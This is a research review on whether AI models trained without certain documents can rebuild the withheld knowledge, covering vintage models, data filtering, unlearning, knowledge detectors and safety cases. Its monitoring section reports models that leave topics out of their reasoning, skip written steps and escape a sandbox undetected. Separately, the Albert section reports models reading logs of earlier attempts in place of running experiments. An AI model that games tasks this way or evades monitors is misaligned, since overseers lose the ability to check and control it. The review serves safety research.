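A vintage model trains only on text published before a chosen date. The withheld domain is everything discovered later, and the training data retain whatever earlier observations led to those discoveries. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have tried versions of this "Einstein test". Philip Ball described them in a 2026 feature for *Nature*, and Zhang Jiaxin (2026) summarised the feature for Chinese readers in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*.

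Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would cost much less. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when the later events are related to the question only as its consequences. A modern model may also appear to work out an answer that it is recalling. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion weights on pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of moving bodies, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing findings. The model chose correctly 87 percent of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48 percent of the time when the researchers replaced every name, about what it would have scored by guessing. The Einstein case was an exception, which the model got right every time even with the names replaced. In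 *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues take the same precaution, removing the technical terms from landmark discoveries before they ask models to find the solutions again.

Training a model from scratch on old text avoids the need for disguise. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest such "vintage" model its developers know of. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Its developers also trained a modern twin, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web.

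No one had built a digital computer by 1930, so the team tested whether vintage models could learn to program in Python. They put several working functions in the prompt, followed by a new problem, and counted the problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models solved a few problems. Every correct solution was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. The vintage models' scores rose slowly with size. Models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, did far better.

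In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but the model may have needed less than that. The copied line contains four arithmetic operators, and replacing one of them with another of the five most common operators gives only 16 possible edits. A program choosing among these at random would find the right one within 100 attempts more than 99 percent of the time.

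The examples in the prompt were essential because Python's keywords are arbitrary, like gallium's name, and nobody could deduce them from the literature of 1930. The experiment therefore measures what a model can do with a subject introduced only in the prompt.

Talkie's weakness has other causes besides its missing knowledge. Its training text comes from scanned pages, and the scanning software makes many errors. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on such text learned 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Talkie did about as well as its modern twin on basic language and number tasks but was well behind on knowledge questions. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of that gap.

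### Einstein's clues in the prompt

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a smaller model with 3.3 billion weights, on text from before 1900. According to Zhang, Hla described physical observations to the model, hoping it would arrive at quantum theory and relativity.

One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but does not give each one more energy, whereas bluer light does. Einstein's explanation was that light arrives in packets, each with energy

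E = hf,

where f is the light's frequency, which is higher for bluer light, and h is a constant. The model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. That comes close to the idea of packets. To explain the observations, though, one also has to connect a packet's energy with the colour of the light, and the word "pulses" does not make that connection.

For general relativity, the prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. A person in a closed lift feels pressed to the floor, and cannot tell whether the lift is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and built the theory on that idea. Because the prompts described the lift, the model did not have to find this starting point among everything else known about physics. Even with this help, the model mostly failed.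 It produced plausible sentences in the style of old physics books but did not relate the phenomena to each other.

The failure is weak evidence about what an able reasoner could derive from the same books, because a model that cannot answer school science questions would probably not rediscover relativity from any set of documents. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave Hla's model, listed as GPT-1900, a standard set of difficult multiple-choice school science questions. Before any training in conversation, it scored 24 percent, about what guessing would give. Talkie scored 36 percent, and a modern model with only 4 billion weights scored 52 percent. Some of this gap comes from the questions' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, of everyday reasoning, in old-fashioned English, GPT-1900's score rose by about four points and the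 modern models' scores fell.

### Checking that nothing later got in

When a vintage model describes a later discovery, its training data may have included a description of it. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, yet an earlier Talkie with 7 billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his time in office. The larger version can produce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Nobody could have inferred the titles of Roosevelt's laws from newspapers of the 1920s, so the filter must have missed some documents.

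Training a model to hold a conversation can also bring in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's models to judge Talkie's answers, and a version of Talkie trained this way wrote in the style of internet lists. For their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited each sample answer to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the".

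TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913. To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They first measured the probability each model assigned to a description of each event. For vintage models, the probabilities began to fall around their cutoff dates, while a modern model's stayed flat. Since a few leaked facts would hardly change these averages, they also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The table gives the share of these events about which each model could add correct information, even if it got the year wrong.

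| Model, after training in conversation | Last year of text | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because a model with a poor memory will also recall few of the facts that leaked. TypewriterLM could say something correct about only a fifth of the earlier events and 0.6 percent, or seven, of the 1,168 later ones. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 35 of the later events leaked into the training text. The estimate would be lower if some of the seven were lucky elaborations of the question, and higher if the training text covered the leaked events more thinly than the earlier ones.

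Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library catalogue dated each series by its first year, so a volume from the 1960s could carry a nineteenth-century date.

Checks on the training text have a similar weakness. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books written before 1840. In a first attempt, the dating rule mistook the surname of a writer who died in 1929 for the name of an ancient dynasty and let in that writer's works. When Liu prompted the resulting model with the names of the emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, its most likely continuation was the start of the next reign's name. Reign names are arbitrary, so the model could not have predicted this one and must have learned it from the training text.

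Liu then rebuilt the collection with stricter rules. Almost all the telltale words those rules searched for disappeared, but this showed only that the rules had run. A search for other telltale words found at least four entire books that seemed to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the model had revealed this material. A developer who filters out a dangerous subject and then searches for the same keywords would likewise confirm only that the filter had run.

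### A disproof that nobody had written

Large models can derive results that cannot have been in their training data because nobody had found them. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT whom Zhang quotes, considers the disproof a real conceptual advance. He says the system introduced new abstractions on a small scale as it worked, rather than searching blindly through possibilities, and also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

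As with Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, a filter for documents stating the conclusion would have removed nothing. But a mathematical proof establishes its conclusion, whereas Swanson's hypothesis still had to be tested in a clinical trial.

A safety filter removes much more than one conclusion. The system that disproved the conjecture could draw on the surrounding field, including methods mathematicians had tried on related problems. A model trained without that field would have to rebuild those methods first. The 2026 result is therefore strong evidence that a model can work out a missing last step, but weaker evidence that it can reconstruct a whole missing subject.

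Researchers also disagree about what kind of reasoning the missing part requires. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes deduction, which works out the consequences of given premises, from abduction, which invents premises that would explain an observation. He grants that a current model could plausibly carry out the deductions of general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it could not have come up with those assumptions, because premises cannot be deduced and the observations available in 1915 were too few to reveal a statistical pattern that would suggest the theory.

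Mullainathan's own work fits this view. He and colleagues trained a model of orbital mechanics on data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

Zahavy's argument gives developers only limited reassurance. A model doesn't need to discover new laws of nature to reconstruct a hazardous application of ordinary chemistry, because the laws are in the textbooks that the filter keeps. The missing knowledge is more likely to consist of consequences of those laws, which a deductive reasoner can work out, and measurements, which it can't.

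### Why checking matters

Suppose a derivation has k steps and a model gets each one right with probability q. If the model can't check its work until the end, the whole derivation succeeds with probability qᵏ. If it can check each step and retry until the step is right, it needs an average of k/q single-step attempts. With q = 0.5 and k = 20, a derivation checked only at the end succeeds about once in a million tries, while one checked at each step takes an average of 40 single-step attempts.

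Mathematical reasoning is easy to check. A model can verify an algebraic step by redoing it another way, and a proof-checking program can verify a formal proof line by line. The premises also contain all the information needed to derive the conclusion.

In laboratory subjects, reasoning can only narrow the candidates, as with the 16 recipes left in the wool-dyeing example. Checking each remaining candidate requires an experiment, and some of the missing knowledge may be practical.

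A model with access to instruments can run experiments itself. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested this with a program called Albert, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Albert runs for up to 24 hours, using a language model to propose hypotheses, choose and run experiments, and revise its ideas. ARIA placed it in five simulated worlds, each with three to six instruments and about five rules that contradict real science, so no document could have taught the model the answers.

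With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causal relationships. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The agency kept the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise false rules, so the figures overstate how much a user could trust the rules from a single run.

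Albert shows that a model can fill a real gap in its information when it can run experiments and see the results. The simulator returned results immediately, whereas laboratory experiments take time and materials and can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. ARIA also found that in early runs the models sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so the agency had to block access to the logs. An overlooked log could reveal the withheld knowledge to the model, just as a document missed by filtering could during training.

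### Finding flaws in programs

Computer security is closer to mathematics than to chemistry because a program's behaviour follows from its code, and anyone with the code can test a conclusion by running it.

Suppose a library's website shows a reader's loans on a page whose address ends in the reader's card number. If the code never checks who is asking, anyone who changes the number will see another person's loans. A filter for security texts would remove the usual name for this kind of mistake, past examples of it and advice on where to look. A model trained without any such texts could still notice the flaw if the code is in its prompt, because it only has to work out what the code does. It could then confirm the flaw on a copy of the site.

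Withholding the subject would still slow the model down, because it would have to think of checking who is making a request without having seen many cases in which someone forgot to. It would also lack arbitrary facts, such as which version of a particular program has a known flaw. But a developer can't remove the basic ability without also removing the ability to program in general, and programming is one of the main things people use these models for.

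Prediction loss would be a poor measure of what a filtered model can still do. Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models fell further behind in predicting cybersecurity text, but a model might predict security articles badly and still spot the missing check on the library's website.

### Giving the model part of the answer

O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models an open-book version of their test, with a passage containing the missing information in the prompt, and the models answered well. Filtering had removed facts about the withheld domain but not the ability to understand a text about it. A search tool that finds such a passage would therefore undo much of the filter's effect.

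A graded version of the open-book test would measure reconstruction. The first prompt could contain a passage that states the answer, the second only the facts from which the answer follows, and the third a chapter of a general textbook. A model that does well on the first prompt but fails on the second can use a stated answer but cannot derive it from the facts. If the model succeeds on the third, and the chapter does not state the answer, the filter offers little protection for that question.

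In *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025), Robert Yang proposes a stricter experiment. Researchers would remove a known result from a model, along with everything that leads directly to it, such as rewordings, supporting lemmas and statements that imply it in a few steps. They would then test whether the model can derive the result again from a permitted set of axioms and tools. For Pythagoras's theorem, this would mean removing the theorem, its rewordings and the standard steps of its proofs, but keeping the axioms of geometry. Success would show that the model can produce knowledge it does not store. The paper reports no results, but suggests starting with mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check the answer.

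Removing the knowledge is difficult. None of the unlearning methods that Wu and colleagues tried could cleanly delete a target's supporting facts. If a trace of the theorem survived in the weights, the model might recall it while appearing to derive it. Training from scratch without the material avoids this but costs far more, and it brings back the problem of missed documents. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of material removed would help. If the model needs longer chains of thought as researchers remove more of the intermediate steps, it is probably deriving the result.

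### Whether written reasoning keeps filtering useful

Even if a capable model can derive what a filter removed, it may have to write out its reasoning to do so, which is why Rathi and Radford expect filtering to stay useful. An unfiltered model asked how to dye wool recalls a recipe, while a filtered model has to work out in writing which salts might bind to the fibre, what heat would do to it and how long to soak it. A monitor, usually a second AI model, can read this reasoning and stop the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of monitoring in general as a promising but imperfect method. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, because developers could destroy it through decisions they make for other reasons.

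The argument depends first on the model needing to write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence against this in December 2026. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some are weakening faster than expected.

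*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng Tech, reports a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. In such cases, there is no written reasoning for a chain-of-thought monitor to check.

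OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when they predict text better after pretraining, which makes this improvement hard to avoid. Some design changes also improve this kind of reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect.

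This finding may apply less to a withheld domain than to mathematics, which the tested models were trained on extensively. If a model can skip written steps in a subject because it predicts that subject well, a model trained without texts on wool dyeing would still need written steps for dyeing questions after it no longer needed them for algebra. But reasoning about dyeing from general chemistry uses skills that the filter does not remove, which may reduce that need. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by training a matched pair of large models, one with the filter and one without, and measuring how much each has to write to answer the same questions.

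The second condition is that the written steps show what the model is working out. ifeng Tech reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, but still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave topics out in ordinary use. Explicit instructions are the relevant case for misuse because the person who wants the withheld information also writes the prompt. However, the instruction itself would look suspicious to a monitor that reads prompts.

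A derivation may also look harmless without any concealment. The filtered model's reasoning about dyes, for example, is general chemistry. The monitor needs information about the withheld subject to recognise what the reasoning could produce, so the developer would have to keep an unfiltered model to do the monitoring. Even then, a user could ask for each step in a separate conversation and combine the results.

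Monitoring only a model's actions is not yet an adequate substitute for reading its reasoning. In another of AISI's tests, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This supports part of Rathi and Radford's argument, that a long and complicated procedure gives a monitor more to notice than a short one.

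This monitoring is not possible for a model whose weights are public, because users can run it on their own machines, where nobody else reads the chain of thought. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filters for this kind of model. If an open model can derive the missing knowledge, writing out the steps takes some of the user's computing time, but the developer never sees them.

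## Whether a never-exposed model can stand for the absence of a capability

Researchers make three claims about never-exposed models, each of which needs its own evidence: that certain documents were absent from the training data, that the model lacks the knowledge in them, and that it lacks the capability this knowledge would give it.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
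| The documents were absent | Training records and an audit of the retained text | Missed documents |
| The knowledge is absent | Questions that the model answers without written reasoning, with controls for shortcuts | Missed documents or inference during training |
| The capability is absent | Attempts at the whole task with written reasoning, tools and further training | Missed documents, inference during training, derivation when asked, or information from a user or search tool |

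Training a model from scratch on filtered data supports only the claim that it did not see the withheld documents, and only as far as the filter worked. Researchers assume more when they treat such a model as known to lack the knowledge, for example to measure how often a test for hidden knowledge gives false alarms. They took this practice from machine unlearning, where the retrained model had a narrower purpose.

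### A standard for removing influence

Cao and Yang named the field of machine unlearning in their 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems to forget a piece of data along with everything computed from it. One reason was privacy. Another was security, since attackers can plant misleading examples in an attack detector's training data. A third was convenience. After a friend borrowed a lab member's laptop and searched for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the lab member kept getting news about the show even after deleting the search.

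In all these cases, particular records cause the problem, so removing their effect solves it. Retraining without the records removes their effect completely but slowly. One program that detects malicious JavaScript took more than a day to retrain. Cao and Yang instead stored the training data's contribution as a small number of sums and subtracted one record's share from them, which took less than a second.

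The formal definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) requires models that have unlearned a record to have exactly the same distribution as models that never trained on it. This matches the later definition by Yoon and colleagues with the tolerance τ set to zero. For Bourtoule and colleagues, a company can certify to a record's owner that it has removed the record by training from scratch without it. They had privacy law in mind, and set aside planted data because repairing the damage to the model's accuracy would be enough in that case.

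A model can meet this standard and still reconstruct a deleted fact. If it infers the fact from other records, the deleted record contributed nothing, and the certificate is still correct. Bogen and colleagues describe a company that retrains a model without one person's records. A user types in the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people. The company has met the definition, but the user has still learned something private. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone, so removing a record's influence may not be enough even for privacy.

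Under copyright law, someone who creates a work independently does not infringe the copyright of a similar one, so reconstruction could help an AI developer's defense. The developer might retrain its model without an artist's picture, show that the new model still produces something very like it, and argue that the picture was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or imitations of the picture may remain in the training data, and because two models trained on the same data can produce noticeably different outputs by chance. Both points also apply to safety. The difference between one filtered and one unfiltered model reflects chance differences between the two training runs as well as the effect of the missing documents.

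### What the weights reveal about the training data

Anyone who receives only a model's weights may be unable to confirm that the documents were absent from its training data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*).

At each step of training, the algorithm works out how each example in a small batch would change the weights and applies the average. Different batches can have the same average. For a model with a single weight, two examples that call for changes of 2 and 4 have the same effect as two others that call for changes of 1 and 5, because both pairs average 3. A real model has far too many weights for an exact match to be likely, so Thudi and colleagues allow a small error. Let wₜ be the weights before a step, wₜ₊₁ the weights after it, and g(wₜ, x) the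 weights that training on batch x would produce. A substitute batch x̃ is close enough if

distance(wₜ₊₁, g(wₜ, x̃)) ≤ ε.

Some tolerance is reasonable, because repeating the same calculation on different hardware also gives slightly different results.

A company that wants to avoid retraining could search for a substitute for every batch that contained the unwanted record. This would give it a plausible training log that omits the record and ends in exactly the weights it already had. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and demonstrated it with standard models and datasets. They conclude that neither the weights nor such a log can prove that a record was absent. An outsider would have to audit the training procedure itself.

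For filtered models, publishing the weights is therefore not enough. O'Brien and colleagues also published their training data. Other researchers can search it for documents the filter missed, but they have to trust that it is the data the team used.

Forging also shows that training history alone cannot establish what a model can do. Two copies of the same weights have the same abilities, even if one came from training on a record and the other from training on substitutes. Training history can still be good evidence, because forging has been demonstrated on individual records. Getting the same weights after replacing a whole science with unrelated text would probably be much harder, and experiments find clear differences between filtered and unfiltered models.

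*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions that depend on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a statistical test of a model's outputs. Such a test is closer to what a safety developer needs, because harm depends on what the model can produce.

### False alarms that are correct

Even an honest record of what a developer removed can mislabel a particular item. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still finish about 40 percent of the passages.

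Some passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data, some survived as shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having read the passage. When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent, so most of the wrong labels came from text that closely resembled the deleted passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which often exist in many slightly different versions. The 40 percent applies only to passages a model had already memorised, so it is not an estimate of how often "never seen" labels are wrong in general.

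Wrong labels matter most when researchers use them to judge another test. A knowledge detector, such as a linear probe, estimates from a model's activations whether the model has knowledge that its answers don't show. Its users need to know how often it gives a positive result when the model lacks the knowledge, and questions about a withheld domain seem an ideal source of such cases.

Suppose a detector fires on 80 percent of the items a model knows and 2 percent of those it does not. Researchers test it on a filtered model, labelling every item from the withheld domain "never seen" and counting every alarm as false. But the model has reconstructed 10 percent of the items from adjacent data. Let h be the rate of alarms on known items, f the rate on unknown ones, and r the share of items that the model reconstructed. The measured false-alarm rate is

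(1 − r)f + rh = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%.

The detector appears to give almost five times as many false alarms as it really does. Out of 1,000 items, it flags 98 and is right about 80 of them, so 18 are false alarms.

| Items reconstructed | Measured false-alarm rate | "False" alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 68% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 82% |

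Improving the detector makes the problem worse. If it flagged 95 percent of known items rather than 80 percent, the measured false-alarm rate would rise from 9.8 to 11.3 percent, and researchers might reject the better version.

They might also raise the detector's threshold until the measured rate fell to 5 percent. If a tenth of the items were reconstructed, the detector could then fire on at most half of those. It would probably also miss about half of the other known items, the ones its users want it to find.

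The calculation assumes that the detector responds as strongly to reconstructed facts as to facts the model has read, but reconstructed facts may be harder to detect. If the detector fired on only 40 percent of them, the measured rate would be 5.8 percent, still nearly three times the true rate. Missed documents have the same effect as reconstruction, and the formula applies to both if r is the share of items the model knows for either reason.

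### A search that finds nothing

The opposite error is to conclude from a failed search that a model lacks a capability. A model has almost certainly never stored the product of two particular six-digit numbers, so a detector that looks for the product before the model starts working will correctly find nothing. But the model may still be able to multiply the numbers on request. Similarly, a recipe for dyeing wool could be missing from a model's weights even though the model can derive it from general chemistry.

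Research on small filtered models could easily overlook this error. These models are too weak to derive much, so they mostly cannot work out the items they have not stored. A larger model may be able to work out more of what it has not stored. Suppose a small filtered model answers 2 out of 100 questions about the withheld domain whether or not it writes out its reasoning, while a large one answers 2 without written reasoning and 30 with it. A search for stored answers could give the same result for both models, even though the large one can answer 15 times as many questions.

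Researchers could instead run the detector repeatedly while the model reasons, and it might fire once the answer has formed. But they would still need to know how often the model reaches an answer, which they could measure more simply by testing its final answers directly.

### The dispute over these models as ground truth

Critics object that a model would rebuild hazardous knowledge with the same abilities that make it useful. A chemist wants a model to combine findings from different papers and fill in a missing step. The model would use the same skill on a withheld subject, so a developer can't leave out only the hazardous use. The developer can widen the filter to remove more of the premises, but then loses useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator that a developer wants to stop from drawing Spiderman. Removing everything about comic books, spiders,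 the colours red and blue, and the human form could make it very hard for the generator to draw him, but the developer would lose far more than intended.

The critics' best evidence from matched models comes from a protein experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, in which larger models gained more from non-viral relatives when predicting the withheld viral proteins. Some of those relatives may have been viral sequences that the filtering missed, but the trend is what one would expect if larger models infer more from the same related data.

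The image generators in *No Safe Dose* provide a second case. Those trained without any images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe output, and the rate rose to 23.1 percent when real pictures replaced synthetic ones in the training data. Fine-tuning on only safe images then increased the unsafe rate in every version of the experiment, including by 9.4 percentage points in one model that had trained on no images labelled unsafe. The paper suggests that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic in general. If so, training on harmless images strengthened an ability that the filter was supposed to withhold. However, an unsafe picture may need only a new combination of familiar things, which is much easier than working out a technical procedure.

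For language models, the critics' evidence is less direct. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, and note that developers often publish too few of them for a precise comparison. The filtering could therefore have failed because the model reconstructed the withheld knowledge, or because the filter missed documents or was too narrow.

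Defenders can reply that reconstruction has been small wherever researchers have looked for it in filtered language models. The models trained by O'Brien and colleagues scored about as well as blind guessing on the cloze test, and putting ordinary biology back into their training data made no detectable difference. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the withheld domain, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. A model that had already reconstructed most of the subject should have needed much less text to recover it.

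Defenders also dispute how much wide filters damage a model's other knowledge. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues report that removing roughly a tenth of the training data had little effect on most tests of other knowledge. They had expected more damage, and came to think that developers more often filter too little than too much. But they tested a 6.9-billion-weight model, and a research chemist may need adjacent knowledge that a model that small would not have learned even without filtering.

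The alternatives to a never-exposed model also have serious faults. An unlearned model may still hold the knowledge, a model told to pretend ignorance certainly does, and tests with invented facts show little about real chemistry. With a never-exposed model, researchers at least know what they tried to remove and can estimate how much they missed. This supports O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to use their models as a test bed for unlearning methods and for studying how missing data change a model's behaviour.

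When the paper was released, co-author Stephen Casper made a stronger claim, saying in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments support part of this, because the models learned slowly from the missing text. But the same models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, and Casper and colleagues later treated reconstruction from harmless data as an open problem. Casper spoke as though the absence of documents ruled out every route to a capability.

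The two sides mostly describe different models. The evidence that models reconstruct little comes from language models with at most 6.9 billion weights, answering questions without extended reasoning. The evidence that models might reconstruct more comes from protein and image models, from gpt-oss (though it is unclear why the filter failed there), and from large unfiltered language models that can combine facts or derive new results. A small never-exposed model could therefore be a poor reference for what large models can work out, even if it is a good one for what small models know.

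### Filtering in a safety case

The distinction between knowledge and capability matters in practice when a developer uses filtering in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one common form, the inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes arguments about outside controls from arguments about a model's intrinsic limits. Its example of an intrinsic argument uses training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests to support the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusal is weak support because the model usually still has the knowledge. Filtering the training data is better support, but it cannot establish a claim this broad,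 because someone could fine-tune the model on the missing documents or connect it to a search tool. A developer could defend a narrower claim, such as that the model cannot complete a given task with no outside documents and no more than a stated amount of reasoning and further training.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) provides a checklist of "defeaters", reasons to doubt an argument, for the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Several apply directly to filtering. One is circularity, where an evaluation is built on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability in question. A developer would make this mistake by adjusting a knowledge detector until it found nothing in a filtered model, and then citing that result as proof that the model lacks the knowledge. Another is equivocation, which a developer would commit by showing that documents were absent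 from the training data and later describing the capability as "absent". The checklist also includes overconfidence in methods that are known to underestimate a capability. An exam that doesn't allow written reasoning may underestimate a model that can derive the answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more modestly describes filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities. A developer can show that filtering reduces a risk by comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one. An inability argument also needs evidence that the filtered model's capabilities are below the level at which it could do harm, which this comparison does not provide.

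### Conditions for sound use

A never-exposed model can still supply good negative examples if researchers check each item instead of trusting the label. They should ask the model about each item with and without written reasoning.

| Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | Suitable use of the item |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Negative example for stored knowledge and, at this level of effort, for the capability |
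| Wrong | Right | Negative example for stored knowledge only |
| Right | Right or wrong | Not a negative example unless a shortcut explains the answer |

One multiple-choice question is not enough to establish whether a model knows a fact, because the model may guess correctly. The chance of guessing correctly on three independent four-option questions about the same fact is 1 in 64. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may hold the fact in a form it cannot use to answer. Testing an unfiltered model of the same size on facts it has read many times can show how often this happens.

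Arbitrary facts, such as gallium's name, make safer negative examples than derivable ones, such as its density. Using both kinds also lets researchers estimate how much the model has reconstructed. Suppose the detector fires on 2 percent of the arbitrary facts in a withheld domain, 9.8 percent of the derivable ones and 80 percent of facts that the model is known to have learned. The estimated share of derivable facts that the model reconstructed is then

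(9.8 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 0.10, or 10 percent.

With 1,000 facts of each kind, sampling error in the two alarm rates gives a 95 percent range of about 7 to 13 percent. With 100 of each, the range is about 2 to 18 percent, which is too wide to be very useful. The estimate also assumes that the filter missed both kinds of fact equally often and that the detector works equally well on both. Researchers can check the detector on an unfiltered model trained on all the facts. Arbitrary facts alone are not enough, because a detector that works well on names may work poorly on procedures, which matter more for safety.

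Researchers can group test questions by equivalent exposure instead of labeling them only "seen" or "never seen". A filtered model might answer questions about how enzymes work as well as an ordinary model that had read five million tokens on the subject, but answer questions about drug brand names no better than a model that had read none. The brand name questions would then be suitable negative examples, and the enzyme questions would belong in an intermediate group. If the detector fires more often as equivalent exposure rises, it is probably detecting partial knowledge in the intermediate group. Repeating the training run would show how much of the pattern is due to chance, though few teams can afford this with large models.

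Researchers who claim that a model lacks certain knowledge should also report the model's size and how broad the filter was. Casper and colleagues find that filters covering a whole field of science or engineering have worked better than filters for niche topics, so a result from one may not apply to the other. Size matters because a larger model may learn more from each document the filter missed and infer more from the remaining data.

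Developers already make capability claims about models far larger than those in the filtering studies. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-weight class whose weights it plans to publish. Kimi is more than 400 times the size of the 6.9-billion-weight models trained by O'Brien and colleagues. Whatever method Moonshot used, a lack of knowledge in the smaller models would be poor evidence that Kimi lacks a capability, so Kimi needs its own tests with written reasoning, tools and fine-tuning.
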